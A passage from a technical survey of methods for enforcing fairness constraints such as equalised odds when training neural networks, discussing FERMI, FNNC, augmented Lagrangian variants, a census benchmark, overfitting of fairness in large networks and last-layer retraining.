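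Another option is to count the people in each cell once, over the whole dataset. In the example above, this means dividing the number of flagged positives from group B by 1.28, the number of positives expected in a batch, instead of by the number actually present. A batch with no such positives gives a rate of 0, and one with three, all flagged, gives 2.3. The second is impossible as a rate, but the average of these estimates over many batches is correct. Because each estimate is a sum over people, its gradient is also correct on average. This method adds noise, especially for the smallest cells.

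### FERMI

Whole-data counts only work for quantities that don't depend on the model. Mutual information and its relatives also involve the share of people the classifier flags, which changes at every step. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, found a way round this for one such measure. Among the negatives, let p(j, g) be the share of people who are in group g and receive prediction j, and let p(j) and p(g) be the overall shares for that prediction and that group. The measure is

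Σ p(j, g)² / [p(j) p(g)] − 1,

summed over predictions and groups. It is zero exactly when prediction and group are independent among the negatives. The same sum over positives covers the other half of separation. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, it reduces to

q(1 − q) × gap² / [r(1 − r)],

where q is group A's share of the negatives and r is the overall false positive rate. The classifier in the opening example has q = 0.67, r = 0.13 and a gap of 0.10, which gives 0.019.

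Estimating this from a batch is difficult because p(j) is in the denominator, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The solution rests on an identity: for positive y, x²/y is the largest value that 2wx − w²y can take as w varies. Once w is fixed, this expression is linear in x and y, which are averages over people, so a batch of any size estimates it without bias. The FERMI algorithm therefore learns a table of w values alongside the network:

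1. Compute the group shares p(g) once, from the whole dataset.
2. Draw a batch, and move the network's weights downhill on the loss plus λ times the rewritten measure.
3. Using the same batch, move the w values uphill.
4. Repeat, and finally return the network from a randomly chosen step.

Lowy and colleagues prove that this method converges for any batch size, even one. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reduce the size of the gradient to ε grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε can require 32 times as many.

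The theorem guarantees only a point where the objective is nearly flat, which need not be a minimum. It also requires smooth functions, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks. λ is a fixed penalty weight, so the gap may end up above a chosen limit. The shares p(j, g) come from predicted probabilities, so, as with the sigmoid surrogate, the measure can be zero when the groups have equal mean probabilities but different error rates.

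The experiments on batch size used logistic regression on Adult, with independence as the fairness criterion. With batches of four, FERMI came close to its results on the full dataset. With batches of one, none of the competing methods beat a naive baseline that replaces a random portion of the predictions with the majority class. FERMI also did nearly as well when the researchers deleted 90% of the entries for sex at random, which left sex recorded for about 3,000 people. Unbiased estimates clearly help in this setting, though a linear model is an undemanding test of them.

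### FNNC's alternating updates

*FNNC*, published in 2020, takes the most direct approach. Its network has two hidden layers, with 100 and 50 units in the smallest version. For each batch of 500 or 1,000 people, the algorithm takes one descent step on the weights and one ascent step on the multiplier. The constraint uses the absolute gap in each batch, so it has the bias described above. Large batches reduce the bias, but a batch of 500 from Adult contains only about 18 women with high incomes. If the true positive rate were 0.7 for both sexes, the absolute gap measured by counting errors in such batches would still average about 0.09. *FNNC* uses predicted probabilities instead, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

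On Adult, *FNNC* reports an accuracy of 85% and almost equal error rates for women and men. The false positive rates are 0.123 for women and 0.113 for men, and the false negative rates are 0.080 and 0.081. These rates are inconsistent with the reported accuracy if they have their usual meaning. About 24% of people in Adult are positive, so the rates would imply an accuracy of 89%.

The likely explanation is the formula discussed earlier, which divides by the size of the whole group. If so, the missed positives are 8% of all women and 8% of all men. Only 11% of the women are positive, compared with 30% of the men, so the false negative rate would be about 0.72 for women and 0.27 for men, which is very far from separation.

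### Two samples for a squared penalty

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term, and with small batches the square brings in the bias again. A variant called SSL-ALM (the stochastic smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method) avoids this by using two independent samples. Writing c for the violation, each step goes as follows:

1. Estimate c on the first sample, and add a small multiple of it to the multiplier λ. If λ grows beyond a cap, reset it to zero.
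2. Estimate the violation again on the second sample, and call it c′. Move the weights downhill on the loss, giving the constraint's gradient from the first sample a weight of λ + ρc′, where ρ is the strength of the squared penalty.
3. In the same move, pull the weights towards an anchor, which is a running average of earlier weights. Then move the anchor part of the way towards the new weights.

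If λ = 0.4, ρ = 1 and c′ = 0.02, the constraint's gradient gets a weight of λ + ρc′ = 0.42. For independent samples, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so the squared term's gradient is correct on average. The anchor damps sudden swings and gives the method the "smoothed" in its name. Without it, the method is the plain augmented Lagrangian (ALM). A nonnegative auxiliary variable turns each inequality into an equality, so c can have either sign.

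### Switching between loss and constraint

The switching subgradient method enforces the constraint without a multiplier. At each step, it estimates the violation on a batch. If the estimate is within a tolerance, the method takes a step to reduce only the loss; otherwise, it takes a step to reduce only the violation. The tolerance shrinks during training, and the final model is drawn at random from those produced in the later steps.

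Noise can easily trigger this rule by mistake. Suppose the constraint allows a difference of 0.005 between two groups' average losses, individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the batch contains 50 people from each group. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the limit. Even if the true difference is zero, only about 4% of batches will show a difference within the limit. Once the tolerance is negligible, the algorithm will use nearly all its steps trying to satisfy a constraint the model already meets.

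### Stochastic Ghost

Stochastic Ghost chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem. It replaces the loss and the constraints with linear approximations, then finds the step that minimises the approximate loss plus a penalty on step length, while keeping the approximate constraints below a limit. The method relaxes this limit when necessary so that a solution always exists.

The best move is a curved function of the data, so a move computed from one batch is biased. To correct for this, the method draws a random whole number N, with probability 0.4 × 0.6^N in the benchmark below, and a batch of 2^(N+1) people. It solves the problem for the whole batch, for each half, and for one further person. The move is then

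[whole − average of the two halves] / probability of N + single.

The term in brackets measures how much the solution changes when the batch doubles. Dividing by the probability of N compensates for how rarely the larger doublings are drawn. Averaged over N, the weighted changes add up to the difference between the single-person solution and the unlimited-data solution, so adding the single-person solution gives the unlimited-data solution.

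This removes the bias but adds a lot of noise. When N = 5, which happens in 3% of steps, the method multiplies the term in brackets by 32. Each doubling of the batch size is 0.6 times as likely as the previous one, so by this formula the average batch size is infinite, and the correction depends on rare, very large batches.

### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared these methods in a benchmark published at the ICLR 2026 conference. It uses census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with nine features each, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The two groups are white people, 30.8% of whom earn more than that, and everyone else, 20.7% of whom do. The network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units and does not take race as an input. With nine inputs, it would have about 2,750 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The paper gives a total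 of 194, which can't be right because there are 2,048 weights between the two hidden layers alone.

The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average losses to 0.005. Kliachkin and colleagues constrained losses rather than error rates because losses are continuous. They also list a version with separate losses for each outcome, but the experiment averages each group's losses over positives and negatives together. It therefore tests whether equalising overall losses improves separation as a side effect.

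Each model was trained ten times, with equal numbers drawn from both groups to estimate the constraint. The table gives means and standard deviations on the 1,792 people in the test set.

| Method | Separation measure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| ALM | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
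| Switching subgradient | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |

With two groups, the paper's separation measure is half the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so the average gap is twice the measure. Ordinary training left an average gap of 0.31. SSL-ALM reduced it to 0.22, a real improvement but still far from separation, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. ALM and Stochastic Ghost also narrowed the gaps, with larger losses of accuracy. Stochastic Ghost's results varied widely between runs, as expected from its noisy steps.

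The switching subgradient method met the loss constraint best, but its separation was no better than with ordinary training. In Kliachkin and colleagues' tuning results, it favoured the constraint over the loss, although they say the opposite at one point. With the settings they chose, it reduced the loss only to 0.57, compared with 0.41 for ordinary training and about 0.7 for an untrained network. Its scores clustered in the middle of the range for everyone, so the two groups had similar average losses and nearly identical score distributions, with an earth mover's distance of 0.018 on test data. But a small shift in clustered scores can move many people across the threshold, and the groups' error rates remained far apart.

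*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (2026)

 trains a second network, an adversary, to guess a person's group from the predictions, and a constraint keeps that adversary competent enough to be a useful opponent. On CelebA, the paper's experiment cut the equalised-odds difference from 0.506 to 0.076, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.8%. A more ordinary adversarial method reached 0.273 with an accuracy of 91.3%. Much larger reductions than those in the census benchmark are therefore possible in a deep network, but five points of accuracy is a substantial price.

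### No guarantee for the full problem

No existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for the full problem. Of the methods in Kliachkin and colleagues' review that can handle sampled constraints, only SSL-ALM, Stochastic Ghost and the switching subgradient method accept inequalities. SSL-ALM's theory covers linear constraints, and Stochastic Ghost's covers smooth functions. The switching subgradient method requires weakly convex functions, which become convex when you add a large enough multiple of the squared weights. This rules out functions with upward-pointing corners like the one in −|x|, which ReLU networks can have.

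The gap in the theory reflects a real difficulty. Bosák and colleagues constructed a problem with a single ReLU unit and two parameters. SSL-ALM, the switching method and their own new method all fail to satisfy its constraint, and can stay arbitrarily far from satisfying it. Their method matched or beat SSL-ALM in experiments, but it has no guarantee of meeting the constraints either.

### Constraints or penalties?

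A fixed penalty would avoid the multiplier updates, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that it is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

Their first argument is that there may be no penalty weight that leads to the right solution, as with Model 3 in the three-model example. In their own example, which minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 subject to sin x ≤ ε, every penalty weight leads to one end of the range or the other. A Lagrangian method with ordinary multiplier updates also fails to find the answer, x = arcsin ε. It succeeds only if the multiplier responds strongly to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total.

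Penalty weights are also slow to tune, because each attempt is a full training run. In one example, where at least half of a network's weights had to equal zero, it took seven runs to find a suitable penalty weight, while a constrained method needed one. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, while raising a permitted gap from 0.05 to 0.10 is a visible decision.

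They acknowledge that penalties may suit soft preferences, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Their criticism also excludes classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations of a limit.

On the census benchmark, the penalty method was more sensitive to tuning than ALM and SSL-ALM. As the penalty weight rose from 2 to 4, the validation loss went from 0.42 to 0.68, close to that of an untrained network. Across twelve settings of ALM and SSL-ALM, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46. But the benchmark does not show that constraints produce better models. A penalty weight of 1 gave a lower loss than SSL-ALM (0.406 compared with 0.447), though a higher average violation (0.010 compared with 0.007). The penalty baseline in the table used a weight of 3, which had a much higher loss.

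A second experiment, on census data from Virginia, compared five categories of marital status. The tuned penalty reached a validation loss of 0.512 with a violation of 0.001, while SSL-ALM had losses of 0.530 to 0.542 with violations of at most 0.001. Kliachkin and colleagues describe the results of the penalty and the constrained methods as comparable, although on test data the penalised model eventually violated the limit for divorced people.

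Penalties also have better theoretical support when batches are small, because FERMI's convergence theorem applies to a fixed penalty weight. The accountability argument holds only if the limit applies to the quantity people care about, but the benchmark limits losses rather than error rates.

Software makes either approach fairly easy to try. Cooper adds Lagrangian methods to the neural-network framework PyTorch. TensorFlow Constrained Optimization does the same for TensorFlow and includes the proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter and colleagues. The *humancompatible.train* toolkit (2025) provides the algorithms from the census benchmark. Computing time is a minor concern, since Bosák and colleagues found that, with 90 to 9,900 fairness constraints, a pass through the data took at most 1.3 times as long as with a penalty.

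### Layers that enforce a constraint

Another approach builds the constraint into the network so that the outputs cannot violate it. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that takes the raw scores for a whole batch and returns the closest scores that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a batch contains four people from group A, with a mean score of 1, and one from group B, with a score of −1. To make the means equal with the smallest total squared change, the layer lowers each group A score by 0.4 and raises the group B score by 1.6, so both means become 0.6.

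Everyone in a group gets the same shift, so the layer acts much like a set of group-specific thresholds, and it requires each person's group as an input when the model is in use. But the network trains with the layer in place. Gradients pass through the layer, which removes any component that would break the constraint, and the network learns to predict well given the shift.

Troxell and colleagues compared training with this layer to applying the same correction only after training. They tested smile detection on CelebA with a limit on the difference in mean scores between groups. A standard image network was 90.4% accurate with the layer and 88.5% accurate with the later correction. Networks trained with a penalty strong enough to meet the limit were only about 50% accurate. For predicting loan defaults among 2,102 small businesses, the layer improved the area under the ROC curve by an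 average of 1.5% over the later correction.

A model can meet the limit in every small batch and still violate it overall. Suppose one batch has nine people from group A and one from group B, all scoring 0.8, and another has one from group A and nine from group B, all scoring 0.2. The gap between the groups' mean scores is zero in each batch, but the overall means are 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. Troxell and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every batch has the same proportions of each group, which stratified sampling ensures.

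Enforcing the limit in very small batches also distorts the scores. On CelebA, the same image network's accuracy fell from 88.9% with batches of 128 to about 75% with batches of four. For a stream of small batches, Troxell and colleagues instead use a multiplier that lets individual batches exceed the limit but bounds the average violation. This bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of batches, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many. With either method, a person's score depends on who else happens to be in the batch, which raises much the same objection as deciding cases by lot.

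The guarantee covers linear constraints on scores, such as equal group means. Troxell and colleagues exclude equalised odds in its usual form because it is neither convex nor differentiable, so the layer can't efficiently find the closest permitted scores or pass gradients through the result. They list a linear version that compares group mean scores separately for positives and negatives, but did not test it.

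That version also cannot enforce separation at prediction time, because equalising the mean scores of the positives requires knowing who the positives are. The true outcomes are available during training, but when a lender scores new applicants, nobody yet knows who will repay. A layer can still enforce equal group means on new applicants, because this requires only their group membership, which is known in advance.

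## Does separation achieved in training hold for new people?

A model scores new people before their outcomes are known, so it can satisfy separation for them only if its error rates on the training data also hold for them. For logistic regression with a few dozen features, they usually do, apart from sampling error, because the model has too few weights to fit individual people. A large neural network can fit every person in the training data, so its error rates there may not hold for new people.

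### A constraint with nothing to correct

Suppose an overparameterised network classifies every training example correctly. Its true positive rate on the training data is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, so the separation gap is zero. A penalty on the gap adds nothing to the loss, and a Lagrange multiplier falls to zero because no limit is violated. The constraint then no longer affects training.

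The network will still make mistakes on new people, probably more often in groups with few training examples. If its true positive rate on new people is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, there is a gap of 0.3 that was not visible in the training data.

Most surrogates have the same problem. As the network becomes more confident, its predicted probabilities approach 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. For each outcome, the groups then have matching mean probabilities, average losses and distributions of predicted probabilities. A surrogate based on raw scores can stay above zero, but it then measures differences in confidence rather than in errors.

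Unlike a separation constraint, an independence constraint conflicts with a perfect fit, because a network that makes no mistakes selects each group at its base rate. On Adult, such a network's selection rates for men and women would differ by 0.19. An independence constraint therefore keeps affecting the network throughout training. Many of the experiments described so far tested independence, so they provide little evidence about whether a separation constraint would hold in a large network.

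### Wider networks

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested the argument in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* by varying the size of the network. They used MinDiff, Google's penalty on the difference between two groups' score distributions, and applied it to positive examples, which targets equal opportunity. The networks predicted whether a person in a CelebA photograph is blond, with sex as the protected attribute. About 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men.

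Width here means the number of channels in a network's first block, and later blocks scale with it. Networks with a width of 11 or more could fit the training data perfectly. The table shows test results without MinDiff and with MinDiff at its largest penalty weight, averaged over ten runs. The gap is the difference between men's and women's false negative rates, in percentage points.

| Width | Error without MinDiff | Gap without MinDiff | Error with MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff |
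|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 48.8 | 5.5% | 37.1 |
| 9 | 5.3% | 44.8 | 5.5% | 42.4 |
| 19 | 5.4% | 44.0 | 5.5% | 41.3 |
| 64 | 5.0% | 42.5 | 5.4% | 41.6 |

MinDiff narrowed the gap by nearly 12 points at width 5, but by only one point at width 64, which is within the margin of error. The training curves show that the overparameterised network soon had no gap on the training data left for MinDiff to reduce. Its prediction loss and its training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, when its gap on test data was still above 40 points.

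The change at the threshold is less sharp than Veldanda and colleagues suggest. A network of width 9 cannot fit the data perfectly, yet MinDiff helped it no more than it helped a network of width 19. The result at width 5 also has a margin of error of about 6 points. And a gap of 37 points is far from equal opportunity, so the penalty was weak on this task at every size.

The second experiment shows that the problem also occurs with logistic regression. It used Waterbirds, whose 4,795 artificial training images place water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, and treated the background as the protected attribute. A fixed network turned each image into a list of features, a random matrix converted the list into between 10 and 10,000 features, and logistic regression made the prediction. MinDiff substantially reduced the gap when there were fewer than about 400 features. Beyond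 that, logistic regression could fit the training data perfectly, and MinDiff had no effect.

### Stopping short of a perfect fit

If a perfect fit disables the constraint, one remedy is to prevent the perfect fit. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with three established ways of doing this:

- Early stopping ends training once the loss on separate validation data starts to rise.
- Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights.
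- Flooding sets a floor b for the prediction loss L by replacing it with |L − b| + b. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.06 counts as 0.14, so the next step raises the loss back towards 0.1. The prediction loss hovers around the floor while training continues to reduce the MinDiff penalty.

The models were compared by their test error after a separate threshold was chosen for each sex to keep the gap to at most 10 points. A lower error means that a model meets the same limit with fewer wrong predictions.

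| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weak weight decay | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and strong weight decay | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

On its own, MinDiff made the largest network slightly worse, but with early stopping or flooding the same network had the lowest error of all. Strong weight decay helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64. Early stopping worked only when it monitored the prediction loss alone. When it monitored the sum of that loss and the MinDiff penalty, the error at width 64 was 6.80%. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well but flooding hardly helped. Smaller batches helped only networks close to the threshold for a perfect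 fit.

The table has no row for early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so some of the improvement may not come from the fairness penalty. But another result suggests that the penalty contributed. With early stopping at width 64, tripling the MinDiff weight lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the same change raised the error slightly, as one would expect if early stopping keeps the penalty active.

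### Chest X-rays

The best-known evidence that fairness constraints fail in large networks comes from Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a large image network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They measured fairness using AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the difference between men's and women's AUC, averaged over the five conditions.

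| Training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty on held-out images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Equal-loss penalty on held-out images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |

On the test images, the equalised-odds penalty nearly doubled the gap. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that large networks overfit to fairness objectives and that constraints can make them less fair.

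The test set is too small to support this conclusion. It contains 234 images, of roughly 129 men and 105 women. If a fifth of them showed a condition and the true AUC were 0.8 for both sexes, the measured gap for that condition would still average about 0.07, by the standard formula for sampling error. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, the gap was 0.007 with or without the equalised-odds penalty.

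The results for consolidation, one of the five conditions, also look like noise. The test AUC was 0.06 higher for women with a penalty weight of 100, but 0.12 higher for men with a weight of 1,000. On the validation images, both gaps were below 0.01. The apparent success of the equal-loss penalty is just as uncertain, since the penalty changed the validation gap by only 0.002.

The experiment also did not measure separation. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different error rates at the threshold a hospital uses. Its equalised-odds penalty used the *FNNC* formula, which doesn't target equal error rates when base rates differ.

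The network overfitted the training images. Its AUC for consolidation was 0.996 on those images and about 0.68 on the validation images. A near-zero gap between the sexes in training was therefore uninformative, as expected from the perfect-fit argument. But the sexes also had almost the same AUC on the validation images, so the penalties had very little to correct.

### Recognising new faces

The face-recognition experiments in the same paper are more convincing. The networks were trained to match photographs to people using about 185,000 images of 9,177 celebrities, then tested on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 other people. Without a fairness penalty, a medium-sized network correctly identified 93.2% of the men's photographs and 88.6% of the women's, a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

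On the training data, a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average losses turned a 3.0-point advantage for men into a 0.5-point advantage for women. On new people, the gap fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 points.

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried requiring a larger margin between different women than between different men during training. In a larger network, this reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set. On photographs of new people, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

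Labelling 30% of the men's training photographs with another man's name was a crude alternative, but it worked better. It narrowed the test gap from 4.6 to 3.0 points, as women's accuracy rose by 0.8 points and men's fell by the same amount. The wrong names presumably stopped the network from fitting the men's training photographs perfectly. On the X-rays, deliberately wrong labels had erratic effects and usually lowered the AUC.

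These experiments measure accuracy in identifying people, which isn't separation either, but they show that a network can equalise its performance on thousands of training examples without equalising it for people outside the training data.

### Harm to groups outside the constraint

A model can also satisfy a constraint on new people but shift the unfairness to groups the constraint does not cover, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose there are 100 positives in each of four groups, and a classifier flags 80 of the young men, 80 of the older men, 60 of the young women and 60 of the older women. The true positive rate is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, but 0.7 for both age groups. Flagging all 100 young women, and changing nothing else, raises the women's rate to 0.8, equal to the men's. But the rate is then 0.9 for young people and 0.7 for older people.

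A linear model can do this too, but a network can more easily change its predictions for one small cluster of similar people. On CheXpert, the equal-loss penalty reduced the test gap between the sexes for consolidation from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. The age comparison is weak evidence because it divides a small test set further.

The face-recognition results are stronger. Cherepanova and colleagues compared the ordinary network with the modified one, which had larger margins for women. Dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the photographs that only the modified network got wrong and 3.8% of those that only it got right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On a separate set of faces labelled by race, the modified network's accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for Asian people, for whom it was already lowest, and by 2.6 points for Indian people, for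 whom it was highest.

One can add the neglected groups to the constraint, but two sexes, four age bands and two outcomes already make 16 cells, some of which will contain very few people.

### The smallest cell

Generalisation bounds make the cost of small cells explicit. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study the expected difference between a model's separation gap on new data and its gap on the training data. They add the gap among negatives to the gap among positives, using predicted probabilities, so the total is at most 2. In its simplest form, their bound on the difference is approximately

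√(2nI) / n_min.

Here n is the number of training examples and n_min is the number in the smallest of the four cells. I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained weights, which measures how much the weights depend on the particular people in that data. If the weights don't depend on the training data at all, I = 0 and the model cannot overfit.

If the smallest cell makes up a share s of the data, the bound equals √(2I/n)/s, so reducing s from 25% to 1% makes the bound 25 times larger. The bound overstates the effect of a small cell. The sampling error of a rate would grow only fivefold, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in the cell.

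For large networks, the simple bound is too loose to guarantee anything. In the blond-hair task, blond men make up about 0.9% of the 162,770 training images. The bound then reaches its maximum useful value of 2 when I is about 26 nats, or 38 bits, and an overparameterised network can memorise far more than that.

Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a second bound that they can estimate from experiments. They take pairs of examples and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair is used for training and which is held out. The bound depends on how much one can learn about the coin tosses from the difference between the fairness gaps in the two sets. On COMPAS the bound closely followed the actual overfitting, but each point on their graphs took 1,050 runs, so it is more useful for research than for certifying a single model.

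In the same experiments, ordinary training and several fairness penalties produced larger gaps on test data than on training data, especially when training data were scarce. Some penalties made this difference twice as large as it was under ordinary training. Drawing half of every batch from each sex reduced one method's test gap in selection rates from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500 training examples. The experiments tested this only for independence. Balanced batches also give less noisy estimates of the gap during training, so better generalisation may not fully explain the improvement.

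*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) gives generalisation bounds on fairness, including one for equalised odds, for classifiers that combine many simple models by majority vote. The bounds cover both a fixed vote and a randomised one. For equalised odds, the calculation uses the share of positives in the data in place of the unknown population share.

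### Separate data for the multipliers

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) divides the training data in two. The model learns from the first half, and the algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multipliers using the constraint violations on the second. If the model satisfies a constraint on the first half but violates it on the second, the multipliers keep rising.

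The held-out penalties on CheXpert sound similar, but they used the held-out images to adjust every weight in the network, so the network could overfit those images as well. Here only the multipliers depend directly on the second half, and there is just one for each constraint. Cotter and colleagues prove that the difference between the violation on the held-out data and the violation in the population is at most about

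B √([m ln(10B/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / 2n),

where m is the number of constraints, n the number of held-out people, δ the probability that the bound fails, and ε the precision of the optimisation. B is the range of values that one person can contribute to a constraint. The size of the network does not appear.

With B = 1, two constraints, 10,000 held-out people, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.03. For error rates, however, B grows as the smallest cell shrinks. If that cell contains 10% of the data, each of its members counts ten times in the average, so B is at least 10 and the bound is above 0.3.

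The theorem requires either a procedure that finds a near-optimal model in every round or strongly convex losses, and neither condition holds for ordinary network training. Cotter and colleagues present the version they used with networks as a heuristic. They tested it on COMPAS using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which was deliberately larger than the task needed. Under the constraint, no group's true positive rate could exceed the overall rate by more than 5%.

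| Training | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.353 | 0.046 |
| All data used for both purposes | 0.353 | 0.038 |
| Separate data for the multipliers | 0.378 | 0.004 |

These figures are averages over 100 random splits. All three methods met or nearly met the limit on the data used to enforce or check it, but only the third came close to meeting it on new people. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, mainly because the network had half as much data to learn from. The third method also improved results on two of the other three tasks, but made almost no difference in matching business listings.

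Using separate data can't fully solve the perfect-fit problem. If the fairness penalty is exactly zero on the half of the data used to train the network, multiplying it by a larger λ still gives zero. In the COMPAS experiment, the network misclassified 15% of its training examples, so the multipliers could still affect training. The surrogate was also a hinge function, which stays above zero until every score clears the threshold by a margin.

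### Larger margins for rare cells

In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose a method that requires such margins. They found that image networks trained on CelebA generalised well in accuracy but poorly in fairness. The gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error.

The analysis starts from a network that already classifies every training example correctly. Such networks can still differ in their margins, or how far the scores in each cell are from the threshold. For a cell with n people and margin γ, the bound on the test error and the separation gap contains a term proportional to 1/(γ√n), so a larger margin can compensate for fewer people. Minimising a simplified version of the bound makes the margin for each outcome proportional to the fourth root of 1/n, after adjusting n for imbalance between the groups.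 For example, an outcome with one-sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin.

During training, *FIFA* subtracts the required margin from the score for the correct answer. If the margin for blond men is 2, a blond man who clears the threshold by 1.5 still counts as an error of 0.5, so the network keeps learning from him. Within each outcome, the less common group can get an extra margin, which the user has to tune. The method needs group membership only in training, and users can combine it with an existing fairness method. Deng and colleagues report that this combination generalised significantly better on several real datasets and also helped logistic regression.

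### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first train the whole network without a constraint. They then freeze the features h(x) and retrain only the last layer's weights, w and b, with a fairness penalty. This second stage is logistic regression on fixed features, so it has far fewer weights with which to memorise individuals in the training data.

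The approach works only if ordinary training learns useful features for the rare cells. Mao and colleagues tested this on the blond-hair task. The original network classified only 27% of people in its worst cell correctly. They then retrained its last layer on 428 images of hair cut out of the photographs and placed on a grey background, which raised accuracy in the worst cell to 86%. The network had already learned to represent hair colour well enough, but its original last layer had not used that representation properly.

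For the main experiment, the last layer was retrained on 6,276 photographs, 1,569 from each combination of sex and hair colour. The table gives the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, averaged over twenty runs.

| Training | Training gap | Test gap | Weighted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer only | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
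| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
| Last layer, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

The first row is the clearest case of the perfect-fit argument, with exact separation on the training data and a gap of 0.5 on new people. Retraining the last layer with balanced data and a penalty reduced the test gap to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The test set has only 180 blond men, but the sampling error of about 0.03 is small compared with this improvement. In a second task, predicting whether a person in a photograph was over 35, the test gap fell from 0.141 to 0.026 and accuracy from 0.804 to 0.781.

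Balancing the data also corrects the penalty that Mao and colleagues used, which follows the *FNNC* formula. The formula divides by the size of the group instead of the size of the cell (the members of a group with the same outcome). When all four cells are the same size, this only halves every gap, so the penalty compares the groups' mean probabilities for each outcome, as it should.

The comparison gives the new method some advantage because the balanced sample includes every blond man from the validation set as well as the training set, while the fully trained network apparently did not learn from the validation images. Having few trainable weights also may not be the main reason for the improvement. Mao and colleagues also prevented the overfitting when they retrained a larger block of layers on the balanced sample instead of the last layer, unless that block was the input layer. Retraining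 the first block after the input layer typically gave the best results.

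## Is it better to constrain training or to adjust thresholds afterwards?

Unlike retraining only the last layer, threshold adjustment leaves the whole network unchanged. It sets a separate threshold for each group after ordinary training. Hardt and colleagues' method works with any model that produces a score and needs no access to the training process. If it performs as well as constrained training, most users don't need surrogates and multipliers.

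### A point that both groups can reach

A yes-or-no classifier has one false positive rate and one true positive rate for each group, so each group is a single point on an ROC plot. In the opening example, group A is at (0.10, 0.75) and group B is at (0.20, 0.50), with the false positive rate first. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point.

If we have only the predictions and the groups, we can only change predictions at random, for example by clearing some of the people the classifier flagged. In group A, these changes can reach any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.10, 0.75) and (1, 1). Group B's triangle has its middle corner at (0.20, 0.50) and lies inside group A's. The best point both groups can reach is therefore on the edge of group B's triangle, so group A has to get worse, as it did with the deliberately worsened classifier described earlier.

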